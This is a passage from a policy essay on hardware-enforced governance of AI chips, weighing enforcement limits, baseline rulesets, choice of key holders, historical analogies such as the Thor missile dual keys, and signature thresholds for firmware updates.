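Aarne and Petrie accept that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have significant potential for abuse. They would confine it to genuine threats to international security, and suggest that states write this limit into their laws or even their constitutions. They also argue that governments are unlikely to adopt anything like flexHEG unless they are convinced that AI may be as dangerous as nuclear technology. In their view, governments that believed this would impose some oversight with or without flexHEG, and flexHEG could make that oversight more private, more transparent and shared among several states.

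O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They want researchers to develop tools that governments can later decide whether to use. They concede that regulators would create risks if they had too much information about chips and too much power to restrict them.

Governed chips would probably be in place before governments became alarmed about AI itself, so someone might already have the power to misuse the chips by then. In the sequence that Petrie and colleagues sketch, the first versions grow out of American export controls and companies' efforts to protect their models from theft. Governments then require the technology in certain data centres, and international agreement comes last. The early steps don't depend on anyone fearing a catastrophe. In Congress, support for tracking chips has come largely from worry about smuggling to China.

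The oversight that governments would impose without flexHEG might also be less coercive. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. Cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of electricity consumption are available now. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power and network use has reached 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Counting operations on the chip still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. A government that became alarmed next year would therefore start with records, inspections and export bans. These can be very intrusive, but none of them lets an official stop a running chip remotely.

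Ordinary oversight is also easier to abandon than a ruleset that only a quorum of states can change, which is meant to survive an election in any one of them. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, and in January 2025 a new administration revoked it. People who worry about AI may regret that, but being able to end oversight easily is valuable when the oversight itself is the problem.

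Alarmed governments would probably impose some oversight anyway. That is a good argument for chips that can prove a narrow fact about their use, because the alternative might be foreign inspectors with access to everything. It is a much weaker argument for keys that can stop chips, since nothing suggests that governments would soon have that power by other means.

### Chips that verify but cannot block

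The simplest limit is to leave enforcement functions out of the chips. The owner of a verification-only chip knows what it is being asked to prove and can refuse, as Aarne and Petrie stress, for example if the request is illegal. Nobody can slow down or switch off a rival's chips, because the chips have no function that allows it.

Under this limit, the keys can't be used to prevent violations. A terrorist group that doesn't fear punishment can break the rules, and other violators may have finished before anyone responds. The right to refuse to provide evidence may also be worth little in practice. A government could demand it as a condition for buying chips or connecting a data centre to the grid, and then punish a refusal without touching the chip.

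The limit is also hard to maintain, because a single firmware update could turn a verification-only chip into an enforcing one unless its owner can decline the update. Engineers could protect owners better with a processor that reads the traffic to and from the AI chip but has no physical means of interrupting it. The key holders then could not add enforcement later, even in an emergency that everyone recognised.

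### Covering only AI data-centre chips

O'Gara and colleagues would apply hardware mechanisms only to the chips that frontier developers use. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. Aarne and Petrie would keep enforcement off personal communication devices. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likewise recommends excluding consumer hardware as far as possible and periodically reviewing which technologies need control.

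This is probably the strongest of the limits, because key holders can't extend their reach to a phone by signing a file. But the percentage understates their reach, because it counts the chip in a washing machine the same as a processor that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Hundreds of millions of people also use AI data centres whenever they ask a chatbot a question, and excluding their phones doesn't protect what they do on hardware they don't own.

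The drawback is that some dangerous computing will remain ungoverned. Consumer chips are improving, and developers have already trained modest models on computers in many different places. The 2024 paper proposes using governed computing to protect society from harmful uses of ungoverned computing. Developers could, for instance, use the largest models to find and repair software flaws before people can exploit them with smaller, uncontrolled models.

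### A baseline that no update can remove

A baseline ruleset would set a minimum of computation that no update could remove. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. If a chip's licence or firmware expired, the chip would fall back on this ruleset instead of shutting down.

One version permits any computation on a small enough cluster of chips. A newspaper or a university laboratory could then keep running small models even if its government disapproved of them. Petrie and colleagues would limit the cluster to a size too small to do anything very dangerous, or to about the amount of computing that criminals could get anyway. The chips would have to confirm how many of them were connected, and that their outside link was too slow for the cluster to work as part of a larger one. Even Castro, who rejects operating licences, calls a similar limit on connections between chips much less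 controversial.

Another version permits particular workloads on clusters of any size. Authorities would sign a specific model with specific safeguards, or a common scientific simulation, and chips would run it indefinitely. If they signed most popular models, the chips that serve ordinary users would need no licence, and only developers would have to apply for one. But signatures would give the companies that held them an advantage over new competitors, whose customers would need licences until their models were approved. A state that could sign its own workloads without other states' agreement could also exempt itself from the common rules. Nobody can be sure that a signed model will stay safe, since people may discover dangerous uses long after its release.

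The baseline level is also hard to set. Petrie and Aarne observe that a generous baseline leaves the authority with little to govern, while a very strict one gives owners almost no protection. Any level that seems right today will allow more powerful models as algorithms improve.

Their most serious objection is that nobody can reliably repair an irrevocable permission. Suppose the baseline lets any cluster of up to 64 chips run without a licence. Two years later an engineer finds a bug that hides some network links from the check on cluster size, and a company uses it to join 500 clusters into one machine with 32,000 chips. The authority writes a repair and every key holder signs it. Normally the next operating licence would require the new version. But a chip without a licence falls back on the baseline, which still has the bug, so the company lets its licences lapse and keeps running the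 machine without the repair.

If the designers made chips accept compulsory repairs to the baseline, key holders could cut the permitted cluster from 64 chips to two and call that a repair. This would pass the signature check just as an honest repair would. Compulsory repairs would therefore let key holders revoke the permission, but without them, flaws in it could be fixed only if the owner cooperated.

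A size limit can be flawed even if its code has no errors. Some AI models, called mixtures of experts, combine several neural networks that each handle certain kinds of input. A developer could train each network on a separate small cluster, and no cluster would hold evidence that its network was part of a larger model. Petrie and colleagues expect that making the networks smaller would hurt performance, and that regulators could compensate for this workaround by lowering the size limits. Regulators could not do so if the limits were irrevocable.

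If the baseline limits the computation in one job, a developer might get around the limit by saving a half-trained model and continuing it as a new job. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips reject outside data unless an auditor or a public record can show that it existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per job and a delay of three months, a training run ten times larger would take at least 30 months. The designers would have to think of this defence before they fixed the baseline, because they could not add it afterwards.

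A compromise would allow changes to the baseline only if every key holder signs, and perhaps also an organisation that represents chip owners. Repairs would then be possible, and any one signatory could block an abusive change. However, the baseline would no longer be a guarantee against the key holders acting together.

Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be technically very challenging for early versions and that designers might add it later. Adding it later carries a political risk, because key holders who had grown used to complete control would have to vote to give some of it up.

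### Rules about future rules

Designers could also restrict what later rulesets may contain. The guarantee processor would include code that no update can replace, which would check each new ruleset and reject any that broke the restrictions, however many key holders had signed it. Dalrymple's original version of flexHEG included such a limit.

Limiting the key holders through permanent code works best when the rules are numbers in a fixed format. The code might contain a single setting, the largest permitted training run, and accept any value between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup> operations. The key holders could then adjust the limit within that range, but even a unanimous vote could not reduce it to 10<sup>24</sup>. The chip only has to compare two numbers. This approach is less flexible, because the authority could not ban a dangerous training method that nobody had thought of when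 the factory made the chip.

If key holders can send any program, the check becomes far more difficult. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can work out what every possible program will do. Designers could restrict the rules to a simple language that the permanent code can analyse, but the rules can address fewer dangers as the language gets simpler.

Some limits are hard to write in any language. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a requirement that future rules should not advantage or disadvantage particular states. A guarantee processor can examine operations, data movements and connections to other chips, but it can't determine a state's interests from them. A register of owners would help only a little, because the code would still need a definition of disadvantage. Almost every rule burdens some states more than others, because states have different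 chips, companies and research programmes. A cap on training runs restricts the country with the largest data centres most, and that may be the purpose of the cap. The code would have to judge why the key holders wanted a cap to tell whether it was fair or spiteful.

Designers can replace the principle with narrower tests that a chip is able to perform, but determined key holders could get round each of them:

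| Limit on future rules | What the chip can check | A harmful rule that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| No rule may single out a device | Whether the ruleset contains device identity numbers | Slow down a chip model sold mainly in one country |
| The cap on training may not fall below 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Whether the new number is high enough | Require an expensive test before every training run |
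| No rule may depend on location | Whether the ruleset uses location data | Forbid a technique that only one state's developers use |

The tests are still useful because they would force key holders to use blunter rules. Those rules would also hurt bystanders and perhaps some of the signatories' own companies, which would make the signatures harder to collect.

### Rules that can only become looser

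A ratchet allows future rules to change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie discuss one that lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. The authority can achieve this by leaving updates optional, so the chip doesn't need any code to judge whether a new ruleset is more permissive. Owners will install the updates that give them more freedom and ignore the rest, so they would not have to fear a later update that made their chips report to a government.

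The rules would have to start strict, since nobody could tighten them afterwards. Aarne and Petrie imagine such rules following a serious AI accident that convinced governments of the danger but left them unsure of its extent. New chips would block all large workloads except approved ones. Data centres that only run approved models would install them first, while older chips continued to run without restrictions. The authority would then add exceptions as researchers learned which kinds of work were safe.

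A ratchet has the same weakness as an irrevocable baseline, because owners can decline a repair that closes a loophole they like. Owners would be under more pressure to accept the repair if newer chips did not share advanced models with chips that run old firmware. But an owner who needs those models to stay in business can't really decline the update. Key holders could also bundle a change owners want with one they don't, such as a large gain in speed with a new reporting requirement.

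Loosening the rules can also be unfair. An exception for one type of model helps the companies that already make it, and an exception for one type of chip helps the states that own those chips. Leaving updates optional doesn't prevent this, because the owners who benefit will install them.

A ratchet may be more useful for a single number than for a whole ruleset. For example, the permitted cluster size in a baseline could start at a few chips and rise as evidence accumulated that larger clusters were harmless. An early mistake would then deprive owners of some computing power rather than give everyone a permission that nobody could withdraw. The key holders would still have to raise the limit sparingly, because better algorithms will make a cluster of the same size more capable every year.

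## Choosing the key holders

Limits built into a chip can stop some harmful updates. The key holders have to stop the rest by refusing to sign, so a good key holder is above all one that can refuse. The proposals suggest many different candidates, and the same five questions apply to each:

- Can it resist pressure? A holder that signs whatever its government or main customer wants adds a signature but no protection.
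- Can it verify what it signs? It needs engineers who can read the firmware and would notice a hidden weakness.
- Can it act in time? A flaw in the firmware may need a repair within days.
- Does it answer to someone who can punish or replace it?
- Does it represent the people the rules affect, including those who own no chips?

No candidate does well on all five. The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has yet held a key of this kind.

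| Candidate | Resists pressure | Verifies code | Acts in time | Answers to | Represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few major states | Very well | Very well | Slowly when they disagree | Their own institutions, and voters in some | Their own citizens, at best |
| A bloc with one key | Only as well as its members do | Unevenly | Slowly, after an internal vote | Member governments | Many states, thinly |
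| An international agency | Poorly against its main funders | Well, if it can hire and gets access | Quickly on technical matters | Its governing board | Whoever sits on the board |
| Supplier and host state | Well, each on its own territory | Supplier better than host | Quickly, if they are allies | Two governments | Two countries |
| Chipmakers and cloud firms | Poorly against their home government | Very well | Quickly | Shareholders and regulators | Paying customers, in part |
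| Independent trustees | Depends on where they live and who pays them | Well | Quickly on routine matters | Whoever appoints them | Nobody in particular |
| Chip owners | Well against outsiders, poorly against their own interests | Large owners well | Quickly when they gain from it | Themselves | Themselves |

### The case for major states

Aarne and Petrie would start with a small group of major states or blocs as approvers, all of which must sign an update before it can pass. They want updates to be hard to pass, because a rule that every approver has signed probably responds to a danger they all recognise. Each approver also knows that it will keep its veto over AI rules. Without that assurance, a militarily strong state that is falling behind in AI might be more tempted to use its military advantage before losing it.

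Major states can also check code better than most other candidates. Aarne and Petrie note the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. The experts most likely to find such a weakness work for other large intelligence agencies, and a Chinese agency would have strong reason to look for one in an American draft.

Smaller countries would benefit from this rivalry even without a key. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that if two rival blocs each supplied a duplicate of a chip's security processor, a third country could trust the result as long as it trusted them not to collude. The same applies to signatures, but collusion is possible because the United States and China would both gain from a rule that kept everyone else behind them.

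Aarne and Petrie argue for keeping the group small because negotiations get slower with each new member and the authority becomes more tolerant of risk. Suppose three approvers must all agree to a new restriction, and would accept it once they put the chance of a disaster at 1, 5 and 20 per cent respectively. The restriction has to wait for the approver at 20 per cent. Adding a fourth approver can raise that threshold but can't lower it. Relaxing a rule has to wait for the most cautious member instead. A large group of approvers would therefore tend to keep whatever rules it started with.

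### Smaller states and the collective key

Giving the keys to the states with the most chips could entrench today's powers. Gomes cites figures from the research institute Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and roughly 15 per cent in China. Gomes also cites Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and AI-capable chips in the cloud regions of just 30. The leading states would hold a veto indefinitely, even if their lead lasted only ten years, because an approver could refuse to sign any update that removed it from the list. People in most other countries would have to live with the rules, since they depend on foreign data centres for advanced AI.

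Aarne and Petrie raise the practical concern that smaller states may not cooperate with an authority that gives them no say. They propose a collective key, with a bloc of such states acting as one approver. In principle this is generous, since a hundred small states would together have the same veto as the United States.

The chip counts only one signature from the bloc, so the bloc has to decide when to sign. If a simple majority decides, 51 of 100 members can approve a rule that ruins the research programmes of the other 49. If every member has to agree, a major power can block an update without taking the blame by winning over just one small state.

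Small states with a valuable vote can expect other countries to offer them inducements. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59 per cent when the country took one of the rotating seats on the UN Security Council. The increase was larger in years with important diplomatic events. Members of a committee that controlled a collective key would probably receive similar offers.

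A bloc such as the European Union could manage a key fairly well because it has a court, a permanent staff and long experience with binding votes. A bloc of all the states too small to get their own keys would have to build those institutions first.

There is still reason to give major states keys, since an authority without the United States or China would govern few of the chips that matter. But the points above are a good reason not to write the names of particular states permanently into the system.

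### How other international bodies choose their members

The UN Security Council's five permanent members are fixed by name: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats set aside for each region. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council were the main victors of the Second World War. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. UN members enlarged the Council from eleven seats to fifteen in 1965 but added only elected seats. Any change to the UN Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members, so a choice that suited the powers of 1945 has lasted for over eighty years.

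The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses a more flexible method. Its Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates usually 13 members of the next Board from the states most advanced in nuclear technology, including at least one from every region. A conference of all the agency's members elects the other 22 for two-year terms, also by region. Most decisions need a simple majority and some need two-thirds, but no member has a veto. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, despite opposition from Russia and China.

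An update authority could choose key holders by a criterion, as the IAEA does for its designated list. A state that became a leading chip producer could then gain a key without a new treaty, and one that fell behind could lose its key. The IAEA's list does change, though slowly in practice.

The Board's majority voting would be harder to copy. Its main recourse against a state in breach is to report it to the Security Council, where the permanent members can veto any action. An update to governed chips would take effect without a further chance to veto it, so the major powers would have much more to fear from losing a vote.

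The most detailed recent proposal for AI has an even narrower choice of decision-makers than the Security Council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

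An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement. Both must consent to every proactive decision. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, and either state can veto its decisions. The Council appoints the body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them at any time. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the training thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council confirms it. Other countries can join the Council's debates only if the Council selects them.

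The draft relies at first on inspectors instead of keys. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve a permitted training run above the lower threshold in writing before it can start, much as a two-key system would require both holders' signatures.

Scher and colleagues write that their Council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such board, so they presumably mean the IAEA's, which the Council resembles only slightly. With two member states that each hold a veto, the Council is more like the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues defend the small number because it allows quick changes, and they leave later membership to negotiation.

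Giving two states a veto each suits a treaty meant to stop something, since a refusal by either state leaves the ban in place. It suits a general update authority less well, because every other country would live under rules it had no vote on. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would have no seat. The draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

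An agency like the Technical Body could also hold a key. Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find or create an institution that all major powers would trust to enforce AI rules, but giving the agency one key among several would require much less trust. The agency could hire good engineers and sign a routine repair without waiting for governments to meet.

Having the agency sign general rules would be safer than having it approve individual jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that approving each workload in advance may be difficult without substantial access to the developer's algorithms. An agency that had read every leading developer's algorithms would be an obvious target for spies. The agency's independence depends on who can dismiss its head. If the American and Chinese governments could dismiss the head whenever they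 agreed, the agency's key would add little to their own.

### Supplier and host: the Thor missiles

The state that makes the chips and the state that hosts them could each hold a key. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives suppliers the larger role. States that produce the latest chips would form a Secure Chips Agreement and decide which security features the chips must have. One option is multiparty control, in which several parties must sign before a frontier training run can begin. The group could also sell chips with limited networking to states it would not trust with normal ones. A host state with its own key would be in a better position than one that was a customer of this group.

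Britain negotiated such a position in 1958, when it agreed to take 60 American Thor missiles, each with a nuclear warhead and a range of 1,500 miles. The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) contains the legal terms, and *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the system worked in practice.

| | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Missiles | Britain owned them, and Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated them |
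| Nuclear warheads | The United States kept ownership, custody and control |
| Decision to launch | Both governments, jointly |
| Launch orders | Each government, through its own chain of command |
| Key that started the launch sequence | An RAF officer |
| Key that armed the warhead | A US Air Force officer |
| Ending the agreement | Either government, with six months' notice after the first five years |

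Each government could therefore physically block a launch. According to a history of the American units hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a detachment at the Feltwell base looked after the warheads and received the American release orders.

The British government cared about appearances as well as control. At one stage it asked for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, Harold Macmillan objected that the American wording would make some people think the missiles would launch automatically if any ally was attacked. The final agreement included his version, which stated plainly that the two governments would decide jointly.

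The American veto became weaker than the British one. Under the original plan, the warheads would have been stored away from the missiles, giving the Americans a second means of control. But getting the missiles ready would then have taken between 24 and 57 hours, and British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. A decision in May 1960 to fit the warheads permanently cut the time to 15 minutes. The US Secretary of State was warned that possession of a firing key would be "the only real control" left.

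That control was imperfect. In the same year an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently with good intentions. Twigge and Scott think it may have been possible for British crews to arm the missiles alone in a crisis, but virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch.

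Whoever hosts governed chips would have the same advantage the RAF had, since the hardware would sit in the host's buildings among its own staff. The supplier's veto would be only as good as the chip's protection against tampering. The supplier's advantage would be that it designed the chip and might know of flaws the host had not found.

The comparison with Thor does not apply when a chip needs a signature to keep running. Either government could keep a Thor missile on the ground by withholding its key, just as withholding a signature from an update usually leaves the old rules in place. But if an operating licence needs both signatures, the kind of veto that protected Britain from an unwanted American launch would let the supplier shut down the host's data centres. A host should therefore want updates to require both signatures but ask that either one be enough for a licence. A supplier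 that wanted an off-switch would not agree to those licence terms.

Even when a state holds a key, individual people control it. Sir Kenneth Cross commanded Britain's bombers and Thor missiles during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He said he could not reach the Air Ministry or the American command by telephone during the crisis, though one of his senior officers remembered continuous contact. If Cross was right, he was in practice deciding for the British government.

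The host's key gave the British public some influence. Labour, the main opposition party, believed that Thor was useful only for striking first, and its hostility was one argument against keeping the missiles longer. The government decided in July 1962 to retire them, and the last left service in August 1963. Soviet citizens within range had no such influence, and neither did any third country that a launch would have drawn into war.

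### When several keys amount to one

The two Thor missile keys were kept in the same place but controlled by different governments. Separate agencies held the two halves of each Clipper chip key, but both agencies answered to the US government. Adding private companies as holders doesn't necessarily prevent one government from controlling updates. Suppose a chip accepts an update with three of five signatures, and the holders are the US Commerce Department, an American chipmaker, an American cloud company, the European Union and Japan. If American law lets the US government order both companies to sign, it can approve any update alone. If it can order them to refuse, it can also block any update.

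We can test a proposed authority by counting the keys that each government can command. Under a k-of-n rule, a government with k keys can pass an update by itself, and a government with n − k + 1 keys can block one. Both thresholds are three in this example. Moving the cloud company's key to a Brazilian university would leave the US government with two keys, too few to pass or block an update by itself.

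The number of keys can overstate how much protection they give, even when no government plans to abuse them. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that someone forces or tricks any given holder into signing a bad update. If the five risks are independent, the chance that at least three holders sign is a little under 1 per cent. If the three American holders always sign the same bad updates, the chance is 10 per cent.

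It is usually easier to stop a key holder from signing an update than to make it sign one. A government can seize the device that stores the key, freeze the holder's bank account or arrest the person who knows the password, but none of these actions produces a valid signature. Even a holder that would resist pressure to sign a bad update may therefore be unable to sign a good one.

A count of the keys each state controls has to include those it could influence through informal pressure. That depends on where the holder is registered, but also on where the key is stored, who pays the holder, and where the signers and their families live. Aarne and Petrie consider splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, but note that the state would have an incentive to make them all vote the same way. A small ally that depends on a larger one for its defence might vote with it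 even without being ordered to.

### Companies, trustees and owners

Chipmakers understand their own hardware better than anyone and could sign a repair within hours. But Aarne and Petrie point out that chipmakers rush to release new chips ahead of competitors, which typically compromises security testing, and that their customers are poorly equipped to notice. The most important chipmaker and several of the largest cloud companies are American, so their keys would mostly duplicate the US government's. A chipmaker's signature would be more useful as a certificate that an update works on its hardware. It would be required in addition to the political signatures and would not count as one of them.

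Independent trustees would be people or organisations that the authority chose for their skill and impartiality, like those who already guard some of the keys to the internet's naming system. They could read the code, publish their reasons and refuse an update without starting a diplomatic crisis. But an individual trustee threatened by a state could only resign or tell the press, whereas a nuclear power could retaliate. The people affected by the rules could also neither choose the trustees nor vote them out.

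Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button to cut AI* describes a version with institutions instead of individuals. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that industrial AI hardware should need up to three signatures a week from major international bodies, one of them non-military, to keep running. The same signatures would work on every device, so the signers could not single out one owner.

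Buterin wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. If all three signatures were required, the non-military body could cause that cut alone by refusing to sign. Few humanitarian or scientific organisations have had to withstand the pressure that such power would bring.

Chip owners could also hold keys. An owner that held the only key would be regulating only itself. A key held jointly by owners, as one of several, might help, because a badly written update would hurt owners and they would probably notice the problem first. However, a few large cloud companies own so much of the hardware that they would probably control this key, and the people most at risk from a dangerous AI system may own no chips at all. It would therefore be unwise to let the owners' key block an update by itself.

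### A five-key authority of states

The simplest serious line-up would give one key to each of these:

- the United States
- China
- the European Union
- Japan and South Korea, jointly
- all other participating states, through a council that they elect

If an update needs signatures from four of the five key holders, including the United States and China, neither country has to fear that the others will slow down its chips, because each can block any update. The two countries also cannot impose a bargain on everyone else, because any two of the other three holders can block it.

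The smaller states' protection depends on how independent the other key holders are. If Washington can persuade both the Europeans and its two Asian allies to sign, a deal between the United States and China is enough to approve an update, even if the elected council refuses. The designers could fix this by making the council an approver as well. That would give it a veto, but it would also give the major powers a much stronger reason to pressure its members.

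Taiwan would get no key, since China would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that recognised Taiwan as a state. India, Brazil and the United Kingdom would have to share one key with dozens of countries that want different things. None of the five holders would have the job of protecting people from their own governments. If all five wanted chips to refuse to run a model that helped people get around censorship, they could sign that rule immediately.

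### A mixed authority of states and trustees

A second line-up would divide six keys into two groups. The United States, China and an elected council of other states would hold one each. The remaining three would go to a computer-security laboratory, a scientific academy and a civil-liberties organisation, each in a different country and none in the United States or China. An endowment would pay for these three organisations' work, so that no government could threaten their funding.

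An update would need all three signatures from the states and two from the trustees. The chip could check this by running its ordinary signature count twice, once against each group's list of authorised signers.

The states would decide whether a rule was wise. The trustees would certify only that the firmware matched its published description and that the rule stayed within the purpose the states had originally agreed on. The trustees could not make rules, so nobody would have to trust them with AI policy.

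This line-up gives better protection against abuses that all the governments would welcome. A hidden surveillance function, or a list of opposition newspapers' chips to shut down, would have to get past at least two trustees. If one trustee lost its key or gave in to threats, the other two could still approve an honest update or block a bad one. But two frightened trustees could delay an urgent repair, so the trustees' locations matter. If all three were in Switzerland, a Swiss court could stop every update in the world.

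Chip owners and AI companies would have no key, and most countries would still share a single key. A dissident would have someone in the system with a reason to object on her behalf, but she could not remove a trustee who failed to do so. The United States and China would also have to accept that two private organisations could stop an arms-control measure both governments had signed.

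## Setting the number of signatures and votes

The authority of states would have five keys and need four signatures for an update. Requiring three or five signatures instead would shift power among the same five holders, because the number determines how many holders are needed to change the rules and how many are needed to block a change.

### How many refusals stop an update

Under a k-of-n rule, an update can still go ahead if n − k holders refuse to sign, but one more refusal stops it. The blocking minority, the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision, is therefore n − k + 1. If an update needs four signatures out of five, any two holders can block it.

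Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs at least n − k votes to block new rules by itself, but the correct minimum is n − k + 1. The error could matter in a negotiation, because they also suggest that states might have different numbers of votes. Suppose there are ten votes (n) and an update needs seven (k). A state that bargained for three votes couldn't block an update, because the other seven would be enough to pass it, so it would need four. The error is most obvious under unanimity, where n − k is zero and a state with no votes would have a veto.

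The number of signatures required, k, should also be more than half of n. If two signatures out of five were enough, A and B could sign a rule that banned a training method while C and D signed one that permitted it, and owners would install whichever they preferred. When k is more than half of n, any two groups large enough to pass an update share at least one member, so contradictory updates can pass only if somebody signs both.

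*Governable AI* (2025), a separate proposal for enforcing signed rules on AI systems, would also require signatures from M of N authorised people, and compares this to a majority vote in parliament. But a parliament usually counts only the members who vote, whereas a chip always needs M signatures, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

This matters most for approvers. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can abstain and let a resolution pass. To copy that, a chip would have to accept a signed abstention in place of an approver's signature, without counting it towards k.

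### Unanimity or a supermajority

If every holder must sign, none can be outvoted, but a new restriction has to wait until the holder most willing to take risks agrees to it. Requiring a supermajority, well above half but short of everyone, reduces that holder's influence.

Suppose five holders agree on the evidence but not on how much risk is acceptable. One would support a restriction once the chance of a disaster without it reached 1 per cent, and the others would do so at 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent. Each would agree to lift the restriction if that chance fell below their own threshold.

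| Signatures required | Holders can impose the restriction once the risk reaches | Holders can lift it once the risk falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 of 5 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 of 5 | 20% | 1% |

With three signatures, the holder in the middle decides both questions. With four, the chips keep whatever rule they started with, strict or permissive, while the risk is between 2 and 10 per cent. Under unanimity, they keep it while the risk is between 1 and 20 per cent.

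Requiring every state to sign can also protect a state that cheats. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way to free its chips from the rules and then refuses to sign any further changes. The other states can't loosen the rules on their own chips, so the cheating state becomes the only one not bound by them. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make a shared ruleset unacceptable to important states. If four signatures out of five were enough, the other four states could change the rules without the cheating state's signature.

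The drawback of a supermajority rule is that most members can act together against another. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept this risk if they were uncertain enough about which of them would be outvoted. That seems unlikely for the United States and China, which both have a fair idea of who would oppose them. A baseline ruleset might make losing a vote more acceptable, since the outvoted state could fall back on the baseline instead of accepting the new rules. But Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

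### The chances of capture and blockage

Suppose again that each of five holders has an independent one-in-ten chance of being captured, meaning forced or tricked into signing an abusive update. Suppose each also has an independent one-in-ten chance of refusing a good update. These figures are invented, but they let us compare the options.

If four signatures are required, an abusive update passes when four or all five holders are captured. There are five ways to choose the four, so the chance is 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.00046. A good update fails when at least two holders refuse, which has a chance of 0.08146.

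| Rule | An abusive update passes | A good update fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.00856 | 0.00856 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00046 | 0.08146 |
| 4 of 5, including two approvers | 0.00028 | 0.21268 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.40951 |

Requiring four signatures instead of three lowers the chance of an abusive update passing by 0.0081 but raises the chance of a good one being blocked by 0.0729, which is nine times as much. If abusive and good proposals were equally common, the fourth signature would be worth requiring only if an abusive update did more than nine times as much harm as blocking a good one. For a fifth signature to be worth requiring, an abusive update would have to do more than 729 times as much harm.

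Good proposals will probably be much more common than abusive ones. If there were ten good proposals for every abusive one, the figures would rise to 90 and 7,290. An update that crippled a country's AI industry could easily be 90 times as harmful as a delay to an ordinary improvement, especially since the holders can amend a blocked proposal and try again. The fifth signature would be much harder to justify this way, because the abusive update would have to be 7,290 times as harmful. Some blocked updates would also be urgent repairs, and losing one could be a disaster.

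Making two of the holders approvers, each with a veto, is as bad a trade-off as requiring a fifth signature. It raises the chance of blockage by 729 times as much as it lowers the chance of abuse. The vetoes add little protection against captured holders, but the United States and China should have them because they probably wouldn't join otherwise.

### Allies and rivals

These figures assume that the holders decide independently, and even one pair of allies makes an abusive update much more likely to pass. Suppose A and B always make the same decision, with a one-in-ten chance that both are captured, while the other three holders remain independent. The chance that an abusive update passes then rises from 0.00856 to 0.028 under a three-of-five rule, and from 0.00046 to 0.0028 under a four-of-five rule.

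The alliance also raises the chance that a good update fails under a four-of-five rule, from about 8 per cent to 12.5 per cent, because the pair can block it by refusing. Under unanimity the chance falls from 41 to 34 per cent, because only four separate decisions could go wrong instead of five.

Rivals create the opposite problem. Suppose exactly one of A and B signs any update on a contested subject, because each objects to what the other favours. A rule requiring all five signatures would then block every such update. A four-of-five rule needs all three of the other holders to sign, and if each has a 90 per cent chance of signing, the update fails 27 per cent of the time. Under a three-of-five rule, it fails less than 3 per cent of the time.

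Holders that distrust each other can also make the same mistake. If all five rely on one laboratory to review the code, or buy signing devices with the same flaw, an attacker may need to succeed only once.

### Weighted votes

If some holders have more votes than others, the chip adds up the votes of everyone who signed and compares the total with a threshold. This is barely harder than counting signers. Working out how much power each holder has is much harder, because power isn't proportional to votes.

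Suppose A and B have three votes each, C has two and D has one, and an update needs six of the nine votes. The Banzhaf index is one way to measure the holders' power. To calculate it, we list every group of holders with enough votes to pass an update. A member has a swing in a group if the group would have too few votes without that member. A holder's share of power is its share of all the swings.

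Six groups can reach six votes:

- A and B (6 votes): both are needed.
- A, B and C (8 votes): A and B are needed.
- A, B and D (7 votes): A and B are needed.
- A, C and D (6 votes): all three are needed.
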